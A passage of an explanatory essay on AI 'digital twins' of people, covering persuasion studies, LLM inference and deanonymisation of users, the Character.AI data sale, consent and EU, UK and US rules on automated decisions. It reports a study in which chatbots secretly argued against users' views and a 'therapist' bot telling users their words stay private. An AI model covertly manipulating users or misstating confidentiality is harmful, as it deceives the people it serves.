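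None of these experiments used anything as detailed as the Stanford interviews, so a full twin might do better. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models each person's explanation of their view on the issue. In earlier tests of twins, material on the same topic helped most, and interviews about other subjects added little. If a person's stated reasons add less than half a point, including their life story may not add much more.

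### Real actions and ordinary use

A sender also has to decide whether to ask the twin which message would change the person's opinion or which would get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which AI models talked to people about real petitions. In the second, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. So even if a twin correctly predicted which message Maya would find most convincing, a different message might be more likely to get her to act.

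Participants in these experiments were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks for three months. For the last eight weeks, some people's chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

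The secret campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A single openly persuasive conversation, which the researchers gave to another group at the end, shifted them by 0.36. These effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote. The chatbot never raised the subject with four in ten people in the secret campaign, although the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. The others usually saw only a few sentences about it.

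This was manipulation in the sense of hidden influence, but it did not use twins. A twin might have helped the chatbot choose its arguments, but it could not have made people talk about the economy. No published field experiment appears to have tested messages on a person's twin and then sent that person the one that worked best.

### Does accuracy matter less here?

A fairly poor twin might be good enough for persuasion, because a wrong prediction usually wastes only a message that cost almost nothing to send. In hiring, a wrong prediction may lead an employer to reject a good applicant. The sender of a persuasive message can also try as many versions on the twin as they like.

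A simple model shows how much a poor twin could achieve. If the effects of different messages on one person follow a bell curve, the expected gain from sending the twin's favourite instead of a random message is:

gain = *r* × *m* × *s*

Here *r* is the correlation, across messages, between the predicted and actual effects on that person, and *s* is the standard deviation of the actual effects. The best candidate typically lies *m* standard deviations above the average, where *m* is 1.87 for 20 messages and 2.51 for 100.

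With an *r* of 0.2 and 20 messages, the gain is 0.37*s*, a fifth of what a perfect twin would achieve. Writing 80 more messages raises it only to 0.50*s*. But if all the messages work about equally well on the person, *s* is small and even a perfect twin would add little. This may be why choosing among replies helped the leading commercial models less than the open ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies varied less.

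Small gains in persuasion can still be profitable when a sender contacts many people. Suppose a company emails a million people, 2% of them buy something, and each sale brings in $20 of profit. If personalisation increased sales by 5%, the same proportional gain as 0.43 points on a base of 8.5, the company would make 1,000 more sales and earn an extra $20,000. But testing 20 messages on each person's twin takes 20 million predictions. At a tenth of a cent each, these would cost $20,000, which cancels the gain even without counting the cost of collecting the data. If better arguments raised sales by 27%, the proportion by which the instruction to use facts raised persuasion, the company would earn an extra $108,000 without knowing anything about its customers. These proportions come from political conversations and may not apply to shopping, but a sender would be wise to improve the message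 before personalising it.

A sender who can tolerate some failed messages can also test them on real people. For example, a company could email five versions to 10,000 customers each, then send the most successful one to everyone else. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) notes that live tests need enough users and typically take weeks, so simulations could help weed out bad ideas beforehand. But real responses also let the company fine-tune a language model on its customers' behaviour, and fine-tuning worked much better than prompting in the Upworthy tests.

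Twins would be most useful when the sender has only one chance, as when a fraudster writes to a company's finance director or a lobbyist meets a minister. The sender cannot test messages on the target first, and may think it worth spending hours on one person. But a clumsy message can put the target on guard, so the argument that accuracy matters less is weakest in these cases.

Failed attempts at mass persuasion can also backfire. In one experiment by Caffier and colleagues, mismatched posts did worse than the others, so guessing wrong about a reader can be worse than not guessing at all. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot was secretly arguing with them rated it as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

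A more accurate twin would be more dangerous to a recipient like Maya, who suffers when the betting company's prediction is right. In screening, greater accuracy would make the twin fairer to the applicant, who suffers when the employer's prediction is wrong.

The small average gains are only partly reassuring, because an average can hide a large effect on a few people. There is little evidence about messages aimed at a weakness. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), AI-written adverts designed for people high in openness got better product ratings from those people than from other readers (4.14 against 3.71). Adverts designed for people high in neuroticism, who worry more than most, showed no such advantage (3.84 against 4.00). But an advert for an ordinary product is a milder test than a free bet offered to a lonely gambler. The betting company could profit from a few people like Maya even if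 its offers had no effect on anyone else. Experiments on ordinary participants' political opinions don't measure how many such people there are.

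## Privacy and consent

Maya, the smoker in the earlier example, told an interviewer that she gambles when she is lonely. A company might be able to learn this without interviewing her. Language models can infer a lot about people from text people wrote for other purposes, and can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymous post. A company could use these inferences to build a digital twin of someone who never agreed to it and doesn't know it exists.

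### What models can learn without someone's help

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o infer the age and sex of 208 real Reddit users from their comments, excluding comments that stated the answer directly. The model identified sex correctly 88.5% of the time and gave an age range that included the true age 81% of the time. A simpler method, which put a person's whole history into one prompt, was correct about 92% of the time overall, but some histories were too long for it. For invented users, the methods inferred eight attributes, including income, occupation and place of birth, with 87% to 89% accuracy. Newer models may do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

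The comments that gave people away, which the model cited as evidence, typically made up about 3% of a person's history. Deleting them protected people much more than deleting the same number at random, but most people wouldn't know which ones to delete.

Conversations with chatbots can be more revealing than public posts. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) studied 240 simulated conversations in which one model played a troubled user and another played the chatbot. The model playing the user was given a profile from a national health survey and told to keep personal details private. A third model could still infer 33% to 41% of the 21 facts in each profile, and its first guess at those facts was right 76.5% of the time. Longer conversations did not reveal noticeably more. Real users might reveal less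 than a model playing them, although the researchers found a similar amount of disclosure in real counselling transcripts.

Models can also attach names to anonymous writing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent with web search correctly named 67% of the users, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers warn that these were easy cases, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide.

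An employer, by contrast, usually knows the applicant's name and wants to find what they wrote under a pseudonym. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts. They found 45% of the true matches at a setting where 99% of the claimed matches were correct. Everyone in that test had an account to find, but an employer couldn't assume that an applicant has one.

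In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, then tested whether models could name those people. The best models succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases. High-confidence guesses from the six strongest set-ups were right 89% to 97% of the time, so someone could discard most of the wrong guesses by keeping only these. Hiding the names of places, organisations and other entities gave little protection. In a sample of interviews whose subjects models had identified, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them after the names were hidden.

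Ordinary people are much harder to identify. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews about work, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They may have missed some, because nobody outside the company that ran the interviews has a list of the people interviewed. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in matching anonymised prompts to their authors. In a group of about 30 users of coding assistants, 50% to 75% could be matched in at least one conversation, but in groups of 500 to 1,500 general chatbot users, the figure was at most 10%. Software that rewrote the prompts to disguise their authors made almost no difference.

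### The sale of Character.AI

Even people who choose carefully whom to confide in cannot control who later owns the record. Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. The assets included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some children had told the bots about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The assets also included IP addresses, location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

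A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. They argued that the company had promised not to sell users' data, and that the proposed terms placed no meaningful limits on how the buyer could use or resell it. The buyer would also not have to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

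Character.AI, however, considered the transfer of chats already permitted by its privacy policy, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Its November contract with the bidder Smirks and Pangs called for a court order moving the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Few users can have had that policy in mind as they typed. When consumer groups tested one of the platform's "therapist" bots, it told them that "anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

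Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It argues that the chats have to move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and says it will not transfer any accounts or data of under-18 users. This addresses one of the main objections, but perhaps not fully, because the attorneys general wanted to protect any chats written by minors, and some of those minors will since have turned 18. The court must still approve the sale, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

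Two years of someone's late-night conversations could be better material for a digital twin than a questionnaire, and the person would have written them without any thought of being simulated. Nobody has reported that the buyer plans to build digital twins of users.

### Does consent to an interview cover the twin?

Participants in twin studies, unlike Character.AI's users, know that researchers will simulate them. Suppose a woman agrees to a two-hour interview for research on social attitudes, and an insurer later asks her twin whether she would exaggerate a claim. There is a simple argument that she never consented to this:

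1. When people consent to the use of their information, they agree only to the purposes they have been told about.
2. Whoever holds a twin can later ask it anything, including questions that nobody had thought of at the time of the interview.
3. Consent to the interview therefore doesn't cover every answer the twin later gives.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) state in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the first version of the Stanford study, that their agents can respond to any stimulus in the form of text, which strongly supports the claim that a twin can be asked anything. Annoni and colleagues list proposed uses that include simulating the dead, simulating patients who can't speak and helping armed forces to plan missions, and one long interview could be used for all three.

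The claim about purposes is easier to attack, because medical research often relies on *broad consent*. People who give blood to a biobank agree to future studies that nobody can yet describe, usually on condition that a committee reviews each one. The woman could likewise agree to any question that academic researchers might ask about social attitudes. The argument would then support only a weaker conclusion, that her consent covers new questions only if they are of the kind she agreed to and come from the kind of people she agreed to, which would still exclude the insurer.

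Broad consent is also harder to justify for twins than for blood samples, because a biobank study normally produces a finding about a disease, while a twin's answer is a claim about one person. Participants can't easily judge what they are giving away. Even the Stanford researchers could not fully explain how the interviews improved some predictions, so they could hardly have warned participants about it.

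Participants may also change their minds. If the twin is a transcript in a prompt, the researchers can delete it by deleting the transcript, although its past answers may survive in other people's files. They can also delete a model fine-tuned on one person. But if a company has trained one model on thousands of people, the only reliable way to remove one person's influence is to retrain the model without their data, which is expensive. Cheaper methods exist, but it is difficult to prove that they have worked.

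The Character.AI sale raises this problem on a large scale. Jones points out that the company was offering its AI models and training datasets along with the chats. If it trained those models on minors' conversations, excluding the conversations from the sale would not remove their influence on the models. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until the court knows how the company built the models.

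The consent argument is weakest for people who never agreed to anything. A woman who describes her divorce in an interview also reveals a lot about her former husband, and someone could use the transcript to simulate him. Risk scores also predict people's behaviour from strangers' data. Asking a new driver for consent wouldn't help much, because the insurer used other drivers' data to learn how to estimate risk.

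For twins, refusing to take part currently offers more protection. When given only demographic facts about a person, the Stanford model trained on other participants' answers was three points more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. So other people's interviews made someone who wasn't interviewed only slightly more predictable, at least on these questions.

### Stanford's access rules

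Park and colleagues at Stanford tried to limit what their agents could later be asked by setting two levels of access. Anyone doing general research can get combined results on a fixed set of tasks. Researchers who want individual agents' answers to their own questions must first pass a review.

These rules address the consent problem by limiting who can ask a twin unrestricted questions. An insurer, for example, couldn't simply log in and ask about one participant's honesty. The restrictions also help protect the interviews, which would be risky to publish even without names because they are about eight times as long as the answers in Wen and Li's synthetic interviews.

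But the reviewers decide for the participant, and she might have decided differently. She might welcome a study of loneliness and object to one on how to sell loans to lonely people, even if both came from respectable universities. The team could reduce this problem by letting participants exclude topics in advance, or by telling them about new projects and giving them time to opt out. Access rules also last only as long as the institution that enforces them, as Character.AI's users have discovered. The rules protect only this collection, and anyone can build twins from the Columbia group's public dataset.

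### When is it wrong to predict someone?

People can object to a prediction on grounds other than consent. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law gives people some control over the data they provide but much less over the conclusions others draw from it. They propose that anyone drawing a high-risk inference should have to justify it beforehand. They count an inference as high-risk if it invades privacy or could damage a reputation, or if it is hard to verify but used in important decisions. Under this proposal, an employer that used a twin built from Facebook posts to predict whether an applicant would steal would have to show that the posts are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable in a hiring decision, and that the method is reliable. The employer could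 not show reliability with the evidence available today. The applicant could also challenge the result afterwards.

However, the word "acceptable" leaves open the most disputed question, which is what data it is fair to use. Credit scores help to predict car insurance claims, for example, but reasonable people could disagree about whether insurers should use them. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right would not settle that disagreement, but it would force insurers to justify using the scores beforehand. That would still be an improvement for drivers who would otherwise never know the scores were used.

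In *Predictive Privacy*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2021) focuses on people whom consent fails to protect. He argues that others violate a person's predictive privacy when they use data about many people to predict sensitive information about that person, against their will or without their knowledge, and the predictions lead to decisions that affect people's wellbeing or freedom. This applies even if the person never disclosed the information. Because the predictions depend on data that millions of others have shared, he argues for protecting privacy collectively instead of leaving it to each individual's choices.

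People have always used what they learned from some people to make predictions about others. A teacher who has taught hundreds of children, for example, may suspect that a new pupil is being neglected at home. Few people would want the teacher to stop noticing this, even though the suspicion is sensitive, the family hasn't agreed to it, and it may lead to a decision that affects them.

Mühlhoff's defenders can reply that automated prediction differs in scale. Lermen and colleagues think their agents mostly use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but at a few dollars a profile, someone could use them to investigate a whole town. A model can also make the same mistake about everyone with a similar profile, for every employer that buys it, while a teacher's mistake affects one family. This reply is fairly convincing, but it changes the complaint from predicting someone's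 secrets at all to doing it cheaply to large numbers of people who can't answer back.

Others object that a prediction fails to treat someone as an individual. On a simple version of this view, an employer should judge an applicant on her own record, not on what people like her tend to do. A twin does not necessarily meet this standard better than a risk score, even though its builder uses the applicant's own words. As with the Columbia twins, its predictions can be based largely on the groups she belongs to, even when it contains a great deal about her.

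The most damaging reply is the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's argument, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), that judgements about individuals also rest on generalisations. An employer who trusts a good reference is assuming that people who did well in their last job usually do well in the next one. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson offers a version of the claim that avoids this objection. He argues that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to how they have shaped their own lives, and not belittling their ability to choose for themselves. An employer can then use statistics, but shouldn't ignore an applicant's ten years of honest work because her twin predicts that she will steal. To follow this advice, though, the employer needs to know about those ten years, so the claim can become a reason to collect more personal information.

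Computer scientist Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make a more practical case against using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. They argue that such systems tend to fail by their developers' own standards. Several of their reasons match evidence from earlier sections: life outcomes are hard to predict, arrests are a poor measure of crime, models are used on people unlike those in their training data, and applicants change their behaviour once they know what is being scored. Even an accurate prediction may not be enough to work out which decision would help. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone treats it as legitimate.

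But many of these flaws are just as serious in human judgement, as unstructured job interviews show. An organisation that rejects a mediocre score in favour of a worse hunch makes less accurate decisions. This objection is strong where someone has to predict, as when a judge decides whether to release a dangerous offender. It is weaker where the organisation could do without a prediction, for instance by offering a training place to everyone who meets the entry requirements, with a lottery if too many people qualify. It is also a weak defence of digital twins of job applicants, because nobody has shown that they predict better than a hunch.

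### Better predictions, worse intrusions

Some of these complaints are about errors and others are about intrusion, and greater accuracy affects them in opposite ways. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, and 100 of them have a history of depression that they have chosen not to mention. The employer asks each applicant's twin about it:

| | Weak twins | Accurate twins |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a history of depression whom the twins identify | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
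| Other applicants whom the twins wrongly flag | 90 of 900 | 10 of 900 |

Better twins reduce the number of people falsely accused from 90 to 10, but they raise the number whose secret the employer has discovered from 30 to 90. The vendor can't answer the second group by pointing to the twins' accuracy, because these people object to having their secrets correctly inferred. It also can't defend weak twins as harmless to privacy, because the employer was still trying to discover people's secrets and will treat the 90 wrongly flagged people as if it had discovered theirs.

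Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chat histories. Most participants found at least one that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was correct and they wanted it hidden. Overall, though, they were more curious than distressed. People willing to give researchers their chat histories may be less worried about privacy than most.

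They were more bothered by who else might see the inferences. They were generally comfortable with the company that ran the chatbot using the inferences, but less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. Some did not object to an accurate inference as long as they could restrict who used it. Such restrictions could partly resolve the conflict, because people can welcome a prediction from one organisation and find the same prediction intrusive from another. A patient who may one day be unable to speak could want her doctors to have the most accurate simulation of her possible, and her employer to have none.

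How serious each complaint is also depends on the information the twin is built from. The Columbia twins only weakly predicted how people ranked relative to each other on most new questions, so error is currently the bigger worry for a twin built from general survey answers. Privacy is the bigger worry for someone who described their depression to a chatbot in plain words, because whoever buys that conversation can read about the depression directly and has little need to predict it.

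## Rules on profiling and automated decisions

People who object to a prediction as wrong or intrusive may have legal rights against whoever uses it. These rights differ a lot between countries, and lawmakers wrote most of them with risk scores in mind. No court appears to have ruled yet on a decision based on a digital twin of an applicant or customer.

An invented case shows how the rules might apply. Nadia applies for a job in an accounts department. The employer collects five years of public posts under her name, builds a digital twin of her from them and uses it to predict how long she would stay. The prediction is that she would probably leave within a year. A recruiter reads this alongside her CV and rejects her. But another woman with the same name wrote one of the posts, which was about wanting to quit work and move to Portugal.

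Nadia would want to know that the employer used a twin, why the twin produced that answer, how to correct the mistake, and whether someone will look at her application again.

### Profiling and Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Risk scores fit this definition, and so does Nadia's twin, even though it answers with a sentence rather than a number.

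The GDPR doesn't ban profiling in general, but the employer needs a legal basis for it. Consent is a poor basis in hiring, because applicants can't easily refuse. The employer would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against Nadia's. It must also limit itself to the data it needs, and it would struggle to show that it needed five years of posts to fill a job in accounts. Europe's data protection authorities warned in 2017 that employers shouldn't assume they can use a social media profile just because it is public.

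The employer must also tell Nadia, normally within a month, that it has collected data about her and where the data came from. She can ask for a copy, which should probably include the twin's answer.

Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

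The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. The GDPR often lets organisations use sensitive information that people have clearly made public themselves. For a solely automated decision, however, it requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If Nadia had posted publicly about her depression, the employer couldn't use the fact that the post was public to justify an automated rejection based on it.

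But a recruiter read Nadia's CV and made the final decision, so the employer would say that the decision wasn't "solely" automated.

### When a score counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU limited the defence that a scoring company only supplies information and its clients make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had made this argument. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency gave the woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

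If the court had accepted this, nobody would have had to explain the score to the woman, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless one of its exceptions applies.

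An employer can't avoid Article 22 just by having a recruiter confirm each rejection. If an outside vendor built Nadia's twin and the employer nearly always followed its predictions, the prediction could count as the decision. The ruling applies less directly if the employer built the twin, because no second company is involved. The question then is whether the recruiter really made the decision. According to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and token involvement isn't enough.

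How strongly a client must rely on a score is still unclear, as a commentary on Mondaq points out. Reliance is particularly hard to judge in hiring, because employers reject most applicants anyway. Suppose 1,000 people apply, recruiters shortlist 50, and the twins predict that 200 of the applicants would leave early. If the recruiters ignored these predictions, and the predictions were unrelated to the applicants' other qualities, they would still reject about 190 of the 200, or 95%. If they rejected all 200, the predictions would almost certainly have influenced them, but the rejection rate for this group would be only five percentage points higher. Nadia couldn't make this comparison, because only the employer has the figures.

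### What explanation the applicant gets

When Article 22 applies, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling on what this means. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which left the refusal unexplained.

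The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow them. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough.

Companies can't withhold information just because the method is a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

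A vendor would find it hard to explain the principles a twin applies, because nobody can fully trace how a language model reached its answer. The employer could ask the twin for its reasons, but would only get another prediction.

Changing the data is more promising. The employer could ask the twin 20 times with all the posts and 20 times without the one about Portugal. If the twin predicted an early departure 16 times with the post and 5 times without it, Nadia would know that this post had counted against her and could point out that it wasn't hers. This might not work for every applicant, because a prediction can depend on hundreds of posts that each have very little effect.

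The GDPR also lets people correct inaccurate data, so Nadia could have the Portugal post removed from her file. She might find it harder to correct the prediction that she would leave within a year, because it is unclear whether a prediction like this is inaccurate data or just an opinion she disagrees with.

German law adds a rule for companies that use a probability score about someone's future behaviour to decide on a contract. The data behind the score must be demonstrably relevant under "a scientifically recognised mathematical statistical method". A vendor would struggle to show this for a twin that produced its answer from a collection of posts. But a twin's answer may not count as a probability score, and the German court in the SCHUFA case seriously doubted that the rule was compatible with the GDPR.

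### Changes in Brussels and London

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's text lists the cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It also says a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made that decision. An employer with thousands of applicants could then more easily argue that it needed to reject some of them automatically.

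The proposal would also make it easier for companies to charge for access requests or refuse them, according to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. For people like Nadia, an access request may be the only way to find out about a twin. A European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights, the German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Digitaler Omnibus*.

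None of this is law yet. A draft circulated among member states early in 2026 appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October and would next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* reports that members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. In mid-November, a coalition of campaign groups was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification (LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026)).

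Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, generally lets organisations make significant automated decisions without needing explicit consent, a contract or a law that authorises them. Organisations must still tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

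The British act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". If Nadia's recruiter always follows the twin, a British employer could probably still reject her this way but would have to let her challenge the rejection. If the recruiter really weighs the evidence, these safeguards don't apply.

### The AI Act's bans

The European Union's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI as well as the data behind them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities and prediction of individual crimes. These three bans took effect in February 2025.

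The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the system also leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The developer need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour, as long as the system has that effect. Ordinary lawful advertising isn't banned just because it persuades people, and neither is lawful psychological treatment.

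A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It could apply to a lender that used twins to find the most desperate borrowers. It is less clear whether the ban covers a betting company that uses a twin to work out when a customer feels lonely. Loneliness isn't on the list, although a gambling disorder might qualify as a disability.

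The ban on predicting crime applies to assessments of a person's risk of offending that are based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Police couldn't build a twin of someone from their posts and treat its violent answers as proof that the person is dangerous. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to the crime. Police could therefore use AI to help assess a suspect whom witnesses had seen at a burglary.

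As in Article 22, much depends on the word "solely". A reoffending score that also uses a person's past convictions may fall outside the ban, although it would still be high-risk under the act. The ban's wording isn't limited to police. An employer that used a twin to predict whether an applicant would steal might come close to breaking it, but the Commission's guidelines suggest that the ban doesn't normally apply to companies that assess such risks as an incidental part of their ordinary business.

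### High-risk systems

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but makes their developers and users meet extra requirements. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, pricing and assessing risk in life and health insurance, and several kinds of policing. Car insurance isn't on the list, so these requirements don't apply to telematics scores.

Developers must manage risks, document and test the system, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell applicants that they are using the system and assign trained people to oversee it. Public bodies and life and health insurers must also assess the likely effects on people's rights before using many of these systems. A person who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies whether or not the decision was solely automated,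 so it would help Nadia even if the recruiter made the final decision herself.

Some systems that only prepare a human decision can avoid the high-risk label, but not if they profile people. Nadia's twin would therefore be high-risk. An employer that built it with a general-purpose chatbot might have to meet the requirements for developers as well as its own, because it had used the chatbot for a high-risk purpose.

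Developers of high-risk systems must also state how accurate the systems are and which measure they used. The act doesn't prescribe a single measure for hiring, so a vendor could report a high normalised accuracy. A regulator that wanted to know whether the twins captured differences between applicants would have to ask for the correlation across people and the predictive validity.

Employers don't have to meet most of these requirements yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, insurance and policing. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gained time and failed to fix what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. Applicants' right to an explanation depends on which systems count as high-risk, so Nadia probably couldn't rely on it before December 2027 either.

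### Colorado and California

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Colorado and California will each begin applying new rules on automated decisions on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's governor signed the state's law in May 2026. It replaced a broader AI act that had never taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay the new law.

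Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. The law covers technology used to "materially influence" one of these decisions, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. General chatbots are excluded only if nobody intends to use them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid it.

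California's threshold is much higher. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making to meet it. It doesn't if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

Suppose the recruiter is undecided about Nadia, and the twin's answer tips the balance. Colorado's law applies, because the twin affected the outcome. California's rules probably don't, because the recruiter also considered the CV and could have ignored the twin. Nadia's lawyer could argue that the recruiter didn't know how to interpret the answer, since nobody had measured how often such twins are right. No court or regulator appears to have settled whether "knowing how to interpret" an output includes knowing its error rate.

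California's rules also exclude many small employers. They cover only businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado's law has no such minimum and covers non-profits.

### Nadia in Colorado

The employer must first disclose that it uses this kind of technology, but a prominent statement on its careers page is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting Nadia, it must explain the decision and the twin's role in plain language, and tell her how to find out who developed the system and what kinds of data it used. She can also ask for a human review.

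The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, consider relevant primary evidence, and not default to the twin's answer. In Nadia's case, the reviewer could look at how long she stayed in previous jobs or ask about her plans. But the employer only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 50,000 rejected applicants might argue that reviewing them all would cost too much.

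Nadia can also correct factual errors in her data, such as the post about Portugal. The law doesn't require the employer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An employer can reasonably object to an applicant rewriting its opinions, but this exemption leaves a large gap for twins, because a twin can draw a false conclusion from genuine posts. An applicant who complained about her old boss, but would happily stay ten years with a better one, has no factual error to correct and can only ask for a human review. Even if Nadia corrects her data, she has no express right to make the employer run the twin again.

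Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. Under an October draft, the state would presume that an output influenced a decision if the output was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026) objects to this in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, because a recruiter can independently reach the same conclusion as the software. That is true, but the draft lets an employer rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. The employer can also prove what the recruiter considered much more easily than Nadia can.

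The draft would also make employers name the sources of their data, including social media companies, and give applicants the predictions on request. The Chamber opposes both, arguing that disclosing scores could reveal how a company's model works. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer groups want stronger rules because they think the draft leaves employers ways to avoid responsibility.

Nadia couldn't sue the employer for breaking this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one extra employee's time.

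The law also doesn't cover predictions used for advertising, fraud prevention or policing. Insurers that are subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying when they sell insurance or handle claims, but they would still have to follow the new law when hiring staff.

### Nadia in California

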